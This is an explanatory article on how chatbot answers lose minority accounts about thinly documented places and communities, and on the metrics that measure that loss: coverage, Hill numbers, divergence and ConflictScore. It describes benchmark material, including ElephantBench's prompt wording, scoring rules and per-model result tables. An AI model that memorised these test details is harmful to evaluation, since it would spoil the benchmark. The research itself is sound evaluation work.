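# Viewpoint loss in AI answers about thinly documented places and communities

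## How an account can disappear from an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. People use chatbots much as they once used encyclopedias and search engines, including to ask about small places and little-known communities. Many of these subjects have few written sources, and those sources contradict each other. A model may then give one version as if everybody agreed on it, and a reader who knows nothing about the place cannot tell that another version exists. Historians, linguists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this problem, but most of their work covers only scarce sources or only conflicting ones.

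An *account* is one version of what happened or is the case, from an identifiable source or group. A *viewpoint* is an account together with the judgement or interest of the people who hold it. For example, the statement that a dam flooded forty houses is an account, and it becomes a viewpoint when the people who hold it add that the state had no right to the land. *Viewpoint loss* occurs when an answer leaves out an account that the available record or the people concerned support, without telling the reader. Every short answer omits something, so an answer that gives one version and warns that local people dispute it does not count as viewpoint loss.

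### From training text to answer

Developers first gather an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and filter out spam, abuse and poor writing. They then train the model on the remaining text to predict the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly changes the model's internal numbers, which eventually hold a great deal of information about the world, though the model cannot look things up in them. A model's *model memory*, meaning what it can state from training alone, depends heavily on repetition, so it is far more likely to retain a claim that appears on ten thousand pages than one that appears on two.

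Raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. This makes answers more useful and readable. But it does little to protect a rare account, because a rater who has never heard of it cannot mark an answer down for omitting it.

Many chatbots also use *retrieval*. Before the model answers, the system searches the web or some other collection and adds the documents it finds to the question.

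### What makes a record thin

A subject is *thinly documented* when few independent sources cover it. Those sources are often written by outsiders. A source is *independent* if it does not merely repeat another, so ten copies of one report count as one source.

The number of documents, the number of independent sources and the number of people who hold a view are easily confused. Suppose a ministry reports that a village moved willingly to a new site, and eight news websites repeat the report. One thesis contains interviews in which former residents describe soldiers forcing them out. The ministry's account appears in nine documents and the residents' account in one, but each has only one independent source. A handful of officials might hold the ministry's view, while most of the village holds the other.

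Real cases can be just as lopsided. Bloemink (2025) describes two villages on an island in New Guinea, with about 130 inhabitants. Nobody had written down their language, Kalamang, until the linguist Eline Visser studied it for her doctorate. Both documents and sources are scarce there. Greenlandic, by contrast, has plenty of pages, but they draw on few sources. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, people who do not speak the language filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations, and many of the pages were unreadable or wrong.

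Whether a source is independent also depends on the question. The historian Jordan Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, discusses a 16-year-old Japanese girl's diary entry on the Battle of Saipan in 1944. The girl was summarising a Japanese newspaper, which was summarising the *New York Times*. Her entry is independent evidence of what a schoolgirl in the Japanese countryside read and felt that August, but not of what happened on the island.

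### Which disagreements an answer should keep

Only some disagreements between sources belong in the answer. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with web search results for each. Annotators with linguistic expertise then labelled how the results for each question related to one another, using five categories that each have their own appropriate response.

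| Relation between the sources | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The *Titanic* set sail on "Wednesday 10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer plainly, without a show of doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? Bus lanes can make it so; US commuters get to work faster by car | Combine the partial answers, without staging a debate |
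| Conflicting opinions or findings | Does fasting help people with diabetes? A few small studies report benefits; other advice warns patients off it | Report the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage, depending on when the source appeared | Give the latest figure, perhaps with a word on older ones |
| Misinformation | The fifth season of *Prison Break* came out on 4 April 2017, or, wrongly, on 30 May | Give the reliable answer and ignore the false one |

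Sources are complementary rather than conflicting if one person could reasonably accept all their answers. Telling which they are can require reading the full articles. For the question of when Toyota "first came", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked contradictory, but the full articles were about different company divisions and different car releases.

An answer should omit a wrong date for *Prison Break*, but it is inadequate if it reports only the benefits of fasting, or names a single "biggest airport" when the sources rank airports by area and by passengers.

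The scheme is harder to apply where documentation is thin. Cattan and colleagues were unlikely to meet this difficulty, since their questions drew 9.2 search results on average and their annotators found only five cases of misinformation. Anyone can check the date of a television premiere, but when two sources disagree about the founding of a village and nothing else survives, it may be impossible to tell whether one of them is false or whether two families remember the event differently. Calling one version misinformation then risks deleting a genuine account. It is safer to leave the disagreement open and tell the reader who holds which version.

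### Where the loss happens

Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, traced a similar path for written history in *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995 (Trouillot, 2015). He argued that silences enter at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. The moments overlap, and Trouillot insisted that silences differ in kind and need different remedies. The path to a language model's answer has more steps, but the same reasoning applies.

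Some accounts are never written down. Before Visser's fieldwork, anything that the villagers told only in Kalamang existed in speech alone, and no amount of training or searching could have recovered it. Other accounts are written down but never put online. The family of the Saipan diarist printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not available online. When Sand asked three chatbots what the girl had written about Saipan, DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no public record. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro described the girl, who spent the battle in Shizuoka, as a typist on Saipan, and gave as the diary's opening words a phrase from a soldier's diary that popular histories often quote. Sand concedes that one question to three systems proves little, but Gemini Pro's answer shows why such a loss can be hard to notice when a better-known story replaces the missing account.

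Text that reaches the web may still be filtered out before a model is trained on it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four filters, of the kind developers use on training text, to sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share for the web at large may differ. The filters also varied widely in what they flagged. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter caught, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3 per cent, while a classifier for abusive language flagged 0.4 per cent. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites an audit in which the quality filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favoured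 text from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

An account can also pass every filter but appear so rarely that the model barely learns it. One website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models for such facts without letting them look anything up. The models recalled both versions more often when the rarer one appeared more often in the web text.

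Retrieval can make up for some of this loss if the search returns the right passage. For most of their questions, Cattan and colleagues took the top ten Google results and kept only the 512-token passages (a few hundred words each) from each page that best matched the question. Some cut like this is hard to avoid, but if the residents' account of a resettlement is in the eleventh result, or deep in a long report whose summary matches the question better, the model never receives it.

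Even when a model receives conflicting accounts together, it may leave one out of its answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and things. The models mostly favoured a government body over a newspaper, and either of them over a private person or a social media user. Showing the social media user's table twice reversed that order, although the repetition added no evidence. A model can therefore choose a ministry's statement over an elder's because of the ministry's rank, or choose a web page over the elder's statement because somebody copied the page.

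An account can be lost at the last stage, when the model writes the answer. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) reports that when the historian Lorna Waddington asked four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management, all four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents extensively. When she asked why, each supplied the missing material at once. The models could evidently produce the content, so scarcity cannot explain the omission. A general question about forestry may not require that content, though, and a single prompt cannot settle whether it does. Cattan and colleagues give a clearer example, an answer on the origin of the hot dog that covers only the Chicago style, although the search results supplied to the model also recorded the rival claims of Frankfurt and Vienna.

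An account may also appear only in part. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where only one side of it appears. They found no Western African city among 280 travel recommendations, which is omission. A generated description of Mogadishu that turned immediately to the civil war is simplification, because it left out most of what residents might say about their city.

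Knowing where an account was lost helps in choosing a remedy. If the model gives the account when asked about it directly, it had learned the account but left it out when writing the original answer. If the account appears only after a user pastes in the document, the model's memory or search had failed. If no document exists, someone has to collect the account by asking people in the community.

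### The problem of false balance

Editors deliberately leave some accounts out, and they are often right to. An article that presented every fringe claim alongside the established finding would suggest that the two had equal support, an error that critics of journalism call *false balance*. Wikipedia tries to prevent this with a rule on *due weight*. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the rule, which says that articles should explain the major points of view, "giving due weight for their prominence". Prominence is judged by reliable published sources, and the views of tiny minorities are generally mentioned only in articles about those views. For example, the general article on the Earth does not mention the belief that it is flat. By the same principle, a language model should give the most space to the account that most good sources support, and requiring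 it to report every account would make its answers worse.

That advice is sound for physics or medicine, where thousands of people with relevant knowledge publish and check one another, and a view that hardly appears in print has usually failed some test. When the record is thin, the number of documents is a poor guide to how many people hold a view or how well founded it is. In the case of the resettled village, nine documents outnumber one because eight websites copied a press office and the people who were there had no way to publish. Official standing does not make up for a thin record either. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they add that institutions tend to reproduce the power relations of their society, and that marginalized individuals can be more credible than the official view where those relations are at stake.

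An answer can report both versions without calling them equally likely. It can state that the ministry reports a voluntary move, that former residents interviewed for one thesis describe soldiers, and that all the news coverage traces back to the ministry. The reader then knows that the accounts differ and has some basis for weighing them.

This reply to the due-weight rule removes one reason for dismissing a rare account but gives no reason to believe it. Some accounts are rare because hardly anyone holds them, or because everyone who looked into them found them false. Counting documents cannot distinguish these from the accounts of people who had no access to print. The reply also fails on settled matters of fact. When Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, it named Julius Streicher as the author, but Ernst Hiemer wrote the book and Streicher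 published it. Presenting the two names as rival accounts would not help a reader, however few pages discuss the book. Physical traces can also settle a question, even in a remote place. Trouillot, who spent a career on what official histories suppress, held that buildings, bodies and censuses limit what any narrative can claim.

Many disputes involve both settled and contested questions. The year the village moved may be beyond doubt while the use of force remains contested. An answer can state the year as fact and give both versions of how the people left.

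## How diversity of viewpoint can be measured

An invented example shows how the available measures work and where they mislead. In this example, ten documents explain why the people of a village moved to a new site. Six report that they chose to go, three that soldiers forced them out, and one that a flood drove them away. Each explanation rules out the other two. When twenty people ask a chatbot why the village moved, nineteen get the answer "by choice" and one gets "by force".

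Whether those answers count as diverse depends on what should vary. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes diversity across responses, where repeated answers differ from one another, from pluralism within a response, where one answer includes several perspectives. A model's responses can have either without the other. If a model gave the same answer twenty times, each time saying that the documents disagree and listing all three explanations with their sources, its responses would not vary, but no explanation would be lost. If it instead answered "by choice" twelve times, "by force" six times and "flood" twice, it would match the proportions in the documents exactly, but each reader would get only one explanation, with no indication that others exist.

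*Overton pluralism* is the aim that a single answer present all reasonable viewpoints on a question. *Distributional pluralism* is the aim that many answers together show viewpoints in the proportions found among people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that success at one is not evidence of success at the other. Overton pluralism is closer to the problem of viewpoint loss, which affects the reader of a single answer. Sets of answers are still worth studying because they can reveal a pattern, such as "by choice" appearing in nineteen answers out of twenty, when a single instance might be chance.

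### Coverage and validity

To check an answer for missing accounts, an evaluator needs a *reference set*, the list of accounts that the answer could have contained. For the village the list is choice, force and flood. Wu and Bodhwani define two ratios:

coverage = accounts found in both the answer and the reference set ÷ accounts in the reference set

validity = accounts found in both the answer and the reference set ÷ accounts in the answer

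Here is how three possible answers score.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| The villagers moved by choice | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Officials report a free choice, former residents report soldiers, and a parish chronicle reports a flood | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| The same three accounts, plus an epidemic that no source mentions | 3/3 | 3/4 |

The second and third answers have the same coverage and differ only in validity, because one of them contains an invention. A developer who rewarded only coverage would encourage models to list every reason a village might move. Rewarding only validity would be no better, since the first answer gets full marks for validity by making a single safe statement.

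Coverage also depends on whether one scores each answer separately or pools them. The chatbot's twenty answers together contain two of the three accounts, so their pooled coverage is 2/3. Each answer contains only one account, so its coverage is 1/3, which is the figure that describes what a reader of one answer saw.

### Splitting text into claims

Calculating either ratio requires first turning prose into a list of accounts. A person can do this by hand for ten documents. In studies with thousands of answers, a language model splits each text into short claims, and another program groups the claims that mean the same thing. Both steps introduce errors, which tend to affect rare accounts.

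In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, list every claim about the topic in passages of three sentences. They compared three wordings of the instruction. The simplest missed an average of 0.06 relevant claims per passage. The one they chose missed 0.25, but its claims were slightly more faithful to the text, scoring 4.69 on a five-point scale against 4.58. These scores came from a second model, whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims). The choice made sense for comparing the overall variety of claims in large samples. It would be a poor one for the village, because the flood may be mentioned in only one sentence of one document and could be lost entirely, whereas missing one of many statements that people left by choice would make little difference.

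Some splitters discard material on purpose. *TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking system, instructs a model to extract only objective sentences that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify. The model would keep "Soldiers emptied the houses in March" but might drop "The state had no right to the land." In that case, the residents' judgement would be lost before any measurement of viewpoint, leaving only their account of events.

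Splitting statements too little causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzes wrong verdicts and reports a recurring pattern in which a statement with several parts was checked as one claim and passed on partial evidence. For example, a checker may mark "The villagers moved by choice after the ministry built them new houses" as supported because the houses are well documented, even if three documents deny that the villagers moved by choice.

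### Grouping claims that mean the same

Grouping claims by similarity of wording can put contradictory claims in the same group. Programs called sentence encoders turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences about similar things get similar numbers. Wright and colleagues show that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial, which differs only by the word "not", have a similarity of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. "They left by choice" and "they did not leave by choice" would probably be grouped together too, and the disagreement would not be counted.

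Their own method uses similarity only to find possible matches. For each new claim, the program looks up the six most similar earlier claims. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another then tests each pair in both directions. The new claim joins a group only if it follows from some member of that group and that member also follows from it. The program applies a further splitting step to groups with more than a hundred claims.

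The stricter test produces more consistent groups, scoring 4.17 on a five-point scale for how far a group's members share a piece of information, compared with 3.48 for grouping by similarity alone. But it also wrongly leaves out more claims. Of the ungrouped claims that resembled a group, about 14 per cent belonged in it, compared with 0.4 per cent with similarity alone. One reason to expect this is that claims differ in their level of detail. "Soldiers forced the villagers out" implies "the villagers left against their will", but the second does not imply the first, so a strict test may keep them apart and count one account twice. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores this kind of partial overlap.

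### An effective number of accounts

Once every document or answer has a label, its variety can go into a single number. *Hill-Shannon diversity* comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a forest or a pond. If pᵢ is the share of account i, then

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Entropy is low when one account dominates and high when all are equally common. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number* of accounts, which is the number of equally common accounts that would have the same entropy.

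The three accounts in the village's documents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.90, and the exponential of that is 2.45, so the record is about as varied as one with two and a half equally common accounts. The chatbot's answers, with shares of 0.95 and 0.05, score 1.22, barely more than one account.

Hill-Shannon diversity is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give rare accounts. A parameter called q sets that weight. With q = 0, every account counts equally, however rare. With q = 1, which is Hill-Shannon diversity, each account counts in proportion to its share. With q = 2, the common accounts dominate. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, recommend reporting at least three Hill numbers.

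| | Choice | Force | Flood | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten documents | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.45 | 2.17 |
| Their six independent sources | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.57 |
| Twenty answers | 19 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.10 |

The middle row shows the result if five of the six "by choice" documents repeat one press report. Those five then count as one independent source, which leaves two sources for choice, three for force and one for the flood. Force becomes the most common account, and diversity rises to 2.75. The formula cannot detect copying, so someone has to find it before counting the sources.

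Unlike raw entropy, an effective number makes it meaningful to call one set of answers twice as diverse as another. If two collections are equally diverse and have nothing in common, pooling them in equal parts doubles the Hill number. For example, if the records of two such villages each have a Hill number of 2.45, the pooled records have one of 4.9.

The number does not measure which accounts a model gives or whether they are real. Answers that blamed the flood six times in ten, soldiers three times and choice once would score the same 2.45 as the documents. Invented accounts can even raise the score. If the chatbot had answered "by choice" fourteen times, "by force" once, and made up five different reasons for the other five answers, it would have scored 3.15, well above the documents.

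Hill numbers also don't measure how different the accounts are. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* makes this point about collections in general. For example, two accounts of a flood that disagree only about which river rose add as much diversity as one account of a flood and another of an army.

Measured diversity also depends on the unit counted. Chao and colleagues distinguish counting individual animals from counting the traps or plots in which a species turned up. The same choice arises with text. If one long ministry report states fourteen times that the move was voluntary, it adds fourteen to a count of claims but only one to a count of documents. Wright and colleagues count claims. The village figures count documents and answers, which keeps one repetitive source from outweighing the rest.

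### Why equal numbers of answers mislead

Comparing two models on the same small number of answers can understate the difference in their diversity, because the sample will include nearly all of a repetitive model's statements but only a fraction of a varied model's. Suppose one model produces five different statements about the village and another produces a hundred, and each model produces all of its statements equally often. The second is twenty times as diverse. But a sample of 22 statements from each will contain about 5 different ones from the first model and about 20 from the second, so the second will look only four times as diverse.

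Ecologists correct for this with *sample coverage*, the share of everything a source would produce that belongs to types already seen. This is unrelated to coverage of a reference set. The 22 statements have a sample coverage of 99 per cent for the first model and 20 per cent for the second. *Rarefaction* means cutting samples down until they are comparable. Here that means cutting the first model's sample to one statement, which brings its coverage down to 20 per cent as well. The comparison then gives the true ratio of 1 to about 20. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) recommend this method over equal-effort sampling because the comparisons are more robust, and Wright and colleagues adopted it for language models.

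In practice nobody knows how many statements a model has in store, so sample coverage has to come from the sample itself. The estimator that Wright and colleagues used relies on rarities:

C = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the size of the sample, f₁ the number of types that occur exactly once and f₂ the number that occur exactly twice. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. In the chatbot's twenty answers only "by force" occurs once and nothing occurs twice, so C = 0.95. By this estimate, about 95 per cent of the chatbot's further answers would repeat an account it has already given. The estimate is high even though the answers omit the flood, because it describes what the chatbot tends to say and contains no information about the village.

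Grouping errors can seriously distort these figures. If the program counts "the families agreed to leave" separately from "by choice", which means the same thing, the counts become 18, 1 and 1. Diversity rises from 1.22 to 1.48 and estimated sample coverage falls to 0.90, even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed. Merging "by choice" with "not by choice" would have the opposite effect, reducing the diversity of the documents from 2.45 to 1.38.

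Biologists met the first of these problems when they began to count microbes by reading DNA, because a misread sequence looks like a new species seen once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) cites samples in which species seen only once made up more than 60 per cent of the supposed species. It replaces the observed number of these single sightings with an estimate based on the species seen two, three and four times. That is reasonable with large samples. In the village's ten documents, no account appears exactly twice or exactly four times, so the correction has almost no data to use. The only account that appears once is that of the flood, and with so few documents, somebody has to read the one that mentions it, because statistics cannot distinguish a rare account from a mistake.

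### Comparing shares

Hill-Shannon diversity describes one collection at a time. To ask how far the answers depart from the documents, one needs a measure that compares two sets of shares, account by account. A common choice is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Call the documents' shares P and the answers' shares Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

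The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one set of shares approximates another. Comparing P with Q directly would give an infinite result, because the chatbot never mentions the flood and the formula would divide by zero. The average M has a nonzero share for everything that appears in either set, so the result stays finite.

For the village, P is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), Q is (0.95, 0.05, 0) and M is (0.775, 0.175, 0.05). The two halves of the formula come to 0.11 and 0.19 bits, and their mean is 0.15 bits. The scale runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for collections with nothing in common. Measured against the six independent sources instead of the ten documents, the divergence rises to 0.35 bits. The chatbot's answers are the same in both cases, but they look closer to the ten documents because copies inflate that record.

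Published figures need careful reading because the same comparison can appear as several numbers. With natural logarithms 0.15 becomes 0.10, and some researchers instead report the square root of 0.15, which is 0.39. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity they mean. They also warn that a model's shares depend on whether researchers sample many answers, read off the probability of the first word or ask the model for percentages.

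A more serious weakness is that the divergence score can be low even when a chatbot omits an account entirely. Suppose a second chatbot answers "by choice" thirteen times, "by force" seven times and never mentions the flood. A third answers "by choice" seven times, "by force" nine times and mentions the flood four times, so it exaggerates both minority accounts but includes all three. Both chatbots diverge from the ten documents by about 0.05 bits, so the score alone does not show that the second left out an account. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend a separate check for rare answers that a model never gives.

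Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, took a similar approach with book reviews, reporting both coverage and divergence. Some models raised nearly all the points that human reviewers did but mentioned the less common ones too rarely, which coverage alone would not have shown.

Divergence can also penalize a good answer. The model that lists all three accounts every time gives each a share of one third, so its divergence from the documents is 0.08 bits. The model that gives each reader only one account, but in the same proportions as the documents, has a divergence of 0.

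### Claims that the sources contradict

A further measure goes back to single answers and examines how they treat disagreement among the documents a model was given. Many fact-checking programs treat those documents as one pool and pass a claim if anything in the pool supports it. By that rule "the villagers moved by choice" is simply correct. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the documents apart. A model splits the answer into claims and then labels each claim against each document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. Two scores follow:

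CS-C = claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts ÷ all claims

CS-R = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents), averaged over all claims

Lower scores are better on both measures. The answer "by choice" makes one claim, which six documents support and four contradict. It scores 1 on CS-C and 0.40 on CS-R, so the measures detect the overconfidence that the pooled check missed.

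The answer that reports all three accounts is harder to score. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, a rule meant to reward careful wording. If the splitter keeps the answer whole, as one claim about who reports what, every document supports some part of it and both scores can be 0. If the splitter divides it into three claims, each has supporters and opponents, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is the average of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, or 0.67. The most informative answer then scores worse than the unqualified "by choice". Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a claim of the form "A reports X" still counts as taking a side.

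Adding the invented epidemic to the answer lowers its CS-C from 1 to 0.75, because no document supports the claim and it therefore does not count as conflicting. Lower scores are better, so the fabrication improves the result. An answer that avoided the question and gave only the undisputed year of the move would score 0, the best possible score. ConflictScore was built to find contested claims that a model presents as settled, so it must be used with measures of coverage and validity to detect other problems.

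It also gives each document the same weight. Merging the copied press reports gives "by choice" two supporters and four opponents, which raises its CS-R from 0.40 to 0.67.

The labels are fairly reliable on familiar material. On 2,293 test items, the paper's main model found about nine in ten of the conflicts and rarely reported one that wasn't there. Of 50 errors examined by hand, 28 were due to mistakes in the answer key, and 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, typically by presenting one view and then another. Local histories often do the same. A thesis that quotes the ministry for a page and the former residents for ten would be hard to label as simply supporting or contradicting the claim that the move was voluntary.

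### Attribution, weight and gaps

A faithful answer about the village would mention all three accounts, identify who holds each one, give each a fair amount of space, and note what nobody recorded. Altering the second answer in the table, which attributes all three accounts, shows how much of this the measures detect.

If the answer omits its sources and reads "They left by choice, or soldiers forced them out, or there was a flood," its coverage and validity stay at 1. Hill-Shannon diversity and Jensen-Shannon divergence also stay the same, because they depend only on which accounts appear. CS-C may improve, because a single hedged sentence is less likely to break into three one-sided claims. To measure attribution, an evaluator has to list pairs of sources and accounts in the reference set, such as "former residents: soldiers", and accept a match only when the answer connects the two. The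 answer without sources would then have a coverage of 0. The same rule would catch an answer that attributed the account about soldiers to the ministry.

If the answer restores the sources but gives eighteen claims to the officials' version and one to each of the others, coverage and validity remain perfect. Diversity falls from 3 to 1.48 if it is calculated from the claims within the answer. Whether that is a fault depends on how much room each account deserves, and the documents, the independent sources and the former inhabitants may each give a different proportion. Wu and Bodhwani ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating how common the views are or deliberately giving neglected ones more prominence. The counts also miss differences in tone, because "officials confirmed" and "villagers alleged" are one claim each.

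Finally, the answer might include an accurate statement about gaps in the record, such as "All ten documents are by outsiders, and none records what the oldest residents remembered." A mechanical splitter would treat this as a fourth item that is absent from the reference set. Validity would drop to 3/4, the same penalty as for the invented epidemic, and Hill-Shannon diversity would rise as if the model had found a new account. Coverage, by contrast, ignores such statements. An answer that gives only "by choice" has a coverage of 1/3 whether or not it warns that other accounts exist, even though the warning separates ordinary brevity from viewpoint loss. Because none of these measures detects the warning, evaluators have to mark statements about gaps separately and check whether the gaps are real.

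### Where the reference set comes from

Coverage, validity and divergence all take the list of accounts as given, so they cannot detect an account that is missing from it. For the village, the list contained three accounts drawn from ten documents. Suppose that former residents, if asked, would add a fourth explanation, that two elders had secretly sold the land. An answer with all three documented accounts would then be scored 3/3 for coverage when the correct score is 3/4. Worse, a model that had picked up the story of the sale and reported it would be marked down for inventing it.

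Majer and colleagues built their reference from 1,000 human reviews of each book and kept another 500 aside, so that they could compare models with people whose reviews had not shaped the reference. Their program found recurring points by grouping similar sentences, and it set aside sentences that fitted no group. Little of importance is likely to disappear that way from a thousand reviews, but in a record of ten documents, a mention of the flood is the kind of sentence that would be set aside.

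Sample coverage is a poor way to estimate how much of the record is missing here. For the ten documents the formula gives 0.90, but Chao and colleagues cite a result that the average squared error of the basic estimator is about 1/n. With ten documents that amounts to a typical error of roughly 0.3, so the estimate is almost worthless. Even an accurate figure would not show how many types are missing because, as they also note, a tiny unseen share can contain any number of rare types. The method also assumes random draws from one pool, and stories that people have only ever told aloud are not in the pool from which documents come.

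People must also decide what counts as one account, and their choice affects the scores. If the evaluator divides "by force" into "soldiers used violence" (two documents) and "soldiers threatened violence" (one), the diversity of the documents rises from 2.45 to 2.97 and the coverage of the answer "by choice" falls from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the villagers' views are the same. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that when perspectives are weighted equally, splitting one into two can increase its influence. They want datasets to record who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it defensible and where those judges disagreed. They also want collectors to look for perspectives that models seldom produce, since a list compiled from model answers cannot include perspectives that all the models omit. The models that match answers to the list also need checking, especially on unfamiliar perspectives.

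Existing studies have mostly dealt with cases where these difficulties are mild. Wright and colleagues chose topics whose English Wikipedia articles were rated at least middling in quality, and they note that this excluded niche subjects. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, all four eligible works on Overton pluralism took their viewpoints from a general population, and none built a separate set for a country or community.

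An evaluator who is unsure of the list can still find out which conclusions depend on it. Wu and Bodhwani suggest repeating an analysis under other plausible groupings and weights. For the village, the verdict on the chatbot's habit of answering "by choice" is the same in every version. The habit's coverage is 1/3 or 1/4, and its divergence is 0.15 bits from the documents and 0.35 bits from the independent sources. But the three-account answer counts as complete in only some versions, depending on whether anyone asked the former residents.

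## Tests of what models remember without sources

Researchers test a model's memory by asking it a question without supplying documents, then comparing its answer with a list the model never sees. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that larger models have improved on average but still fail on rare and cultural knowledge.

Most such tests accept only one answer per question, so they cannot show when a model has left out a second account. ElephantBench, a question set by Pan and colleagues, has at least two accepted answers to every question. It tests disagreement directly, but it only partly tests knowledge of thinly documented subjects because many of its subjects are famous. LocalBench, a set of questions about US counties, tests knowledge of small places but not disagreement.

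### How ElephantBench works

Pan and colleagues ran a quality filter over a large web collection and kept the pages that failed, which developers usually discard. Developers often repeat well-regarded pages during training, so facts on rejected pages probably appear less often. A language model labelled each page by subject. It then compared pages that shared a label or mentioned the same person, place or event, and checked for contradictions, meaning two values for the same attribute of the same subject, such as two birth dates for one woman.

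OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 contradictions. Half named the subject and half described it through clues. A model then confirmed that the pages contained the answers, a program searched the web for separate support for each answer, and three of the paper's authors reviewed the evidence. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained.

The web search excluded the most thinly documented facts, because it rejected any answer supported only by the original page or a repost of it. In the previous section's invented village, only one parish chronicle mentions the flood, so the program would have discarded a question about it.

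The prompt instructed the models to answer from their training alone, in three sentences at most. If they recalled that reputable sources differ, they were to "state all the values you recall and briefly note that sources disagree". If they knew one value, they were to give only that, and if they knew none, to say so. People rarely add such instructions when they ask about a place, so models probably mention the second account less often in ordinary use than in this test.

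GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the answers. *Complete recall* means that an answer contains every account on the list and asserts nothing wrong. *Partial recall* means that it contains at least one account but not all, again with nothing wrong. *Failed recall* means that it contains none of them or asserts a wrong one. A further figure leaves the failures aside:

conditional completeness = complete ÷ (complete + partial)

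Admissions of not knowing and invented dates both count as failed recall. Like coverage, the scoring also gives no credit for a warning that some records differ.

### What the models recalled

The test covered 32 models. These are the results for eight of them, in per cent.

| Model | Failed | Partial | Complete | Conditional completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.38 | 45.25 | 52.38 | 53.65 |
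| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.19 | 47.44 | 50.37 | 51.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.65 | 47.17 | 50.18 | 51.55 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.83 | 52.19 | 44.97 | 46.28 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 5.39 | 50.46 | 44.15 | 46.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.50 | 59.23 | 32.27 | 35.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.50 | 46.25 | 12.25 | 20.94 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 81.35 | 17.00 | 1.65 | 8.82 |

The strongest models nearly always recalled something. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed on only 2.4 per cent of the questions, but on 45.3 per cent it gave one account and left out another. A conventional test with one accepted answer could have marked many of those answers correct.

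Larger Qwen models recalled more. The number in each model's name is its count of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, in billions. Between the smallest and the largest, complete recall rose by about 31 percentage points and partial recall by 42, so the larger model's extra knowledge more often included one account than both. Other factors also matter, since Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Google's larger Gemma-4-31B. Better recall on request does not make ordinary answers more varied. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) reports less variety from larger models.

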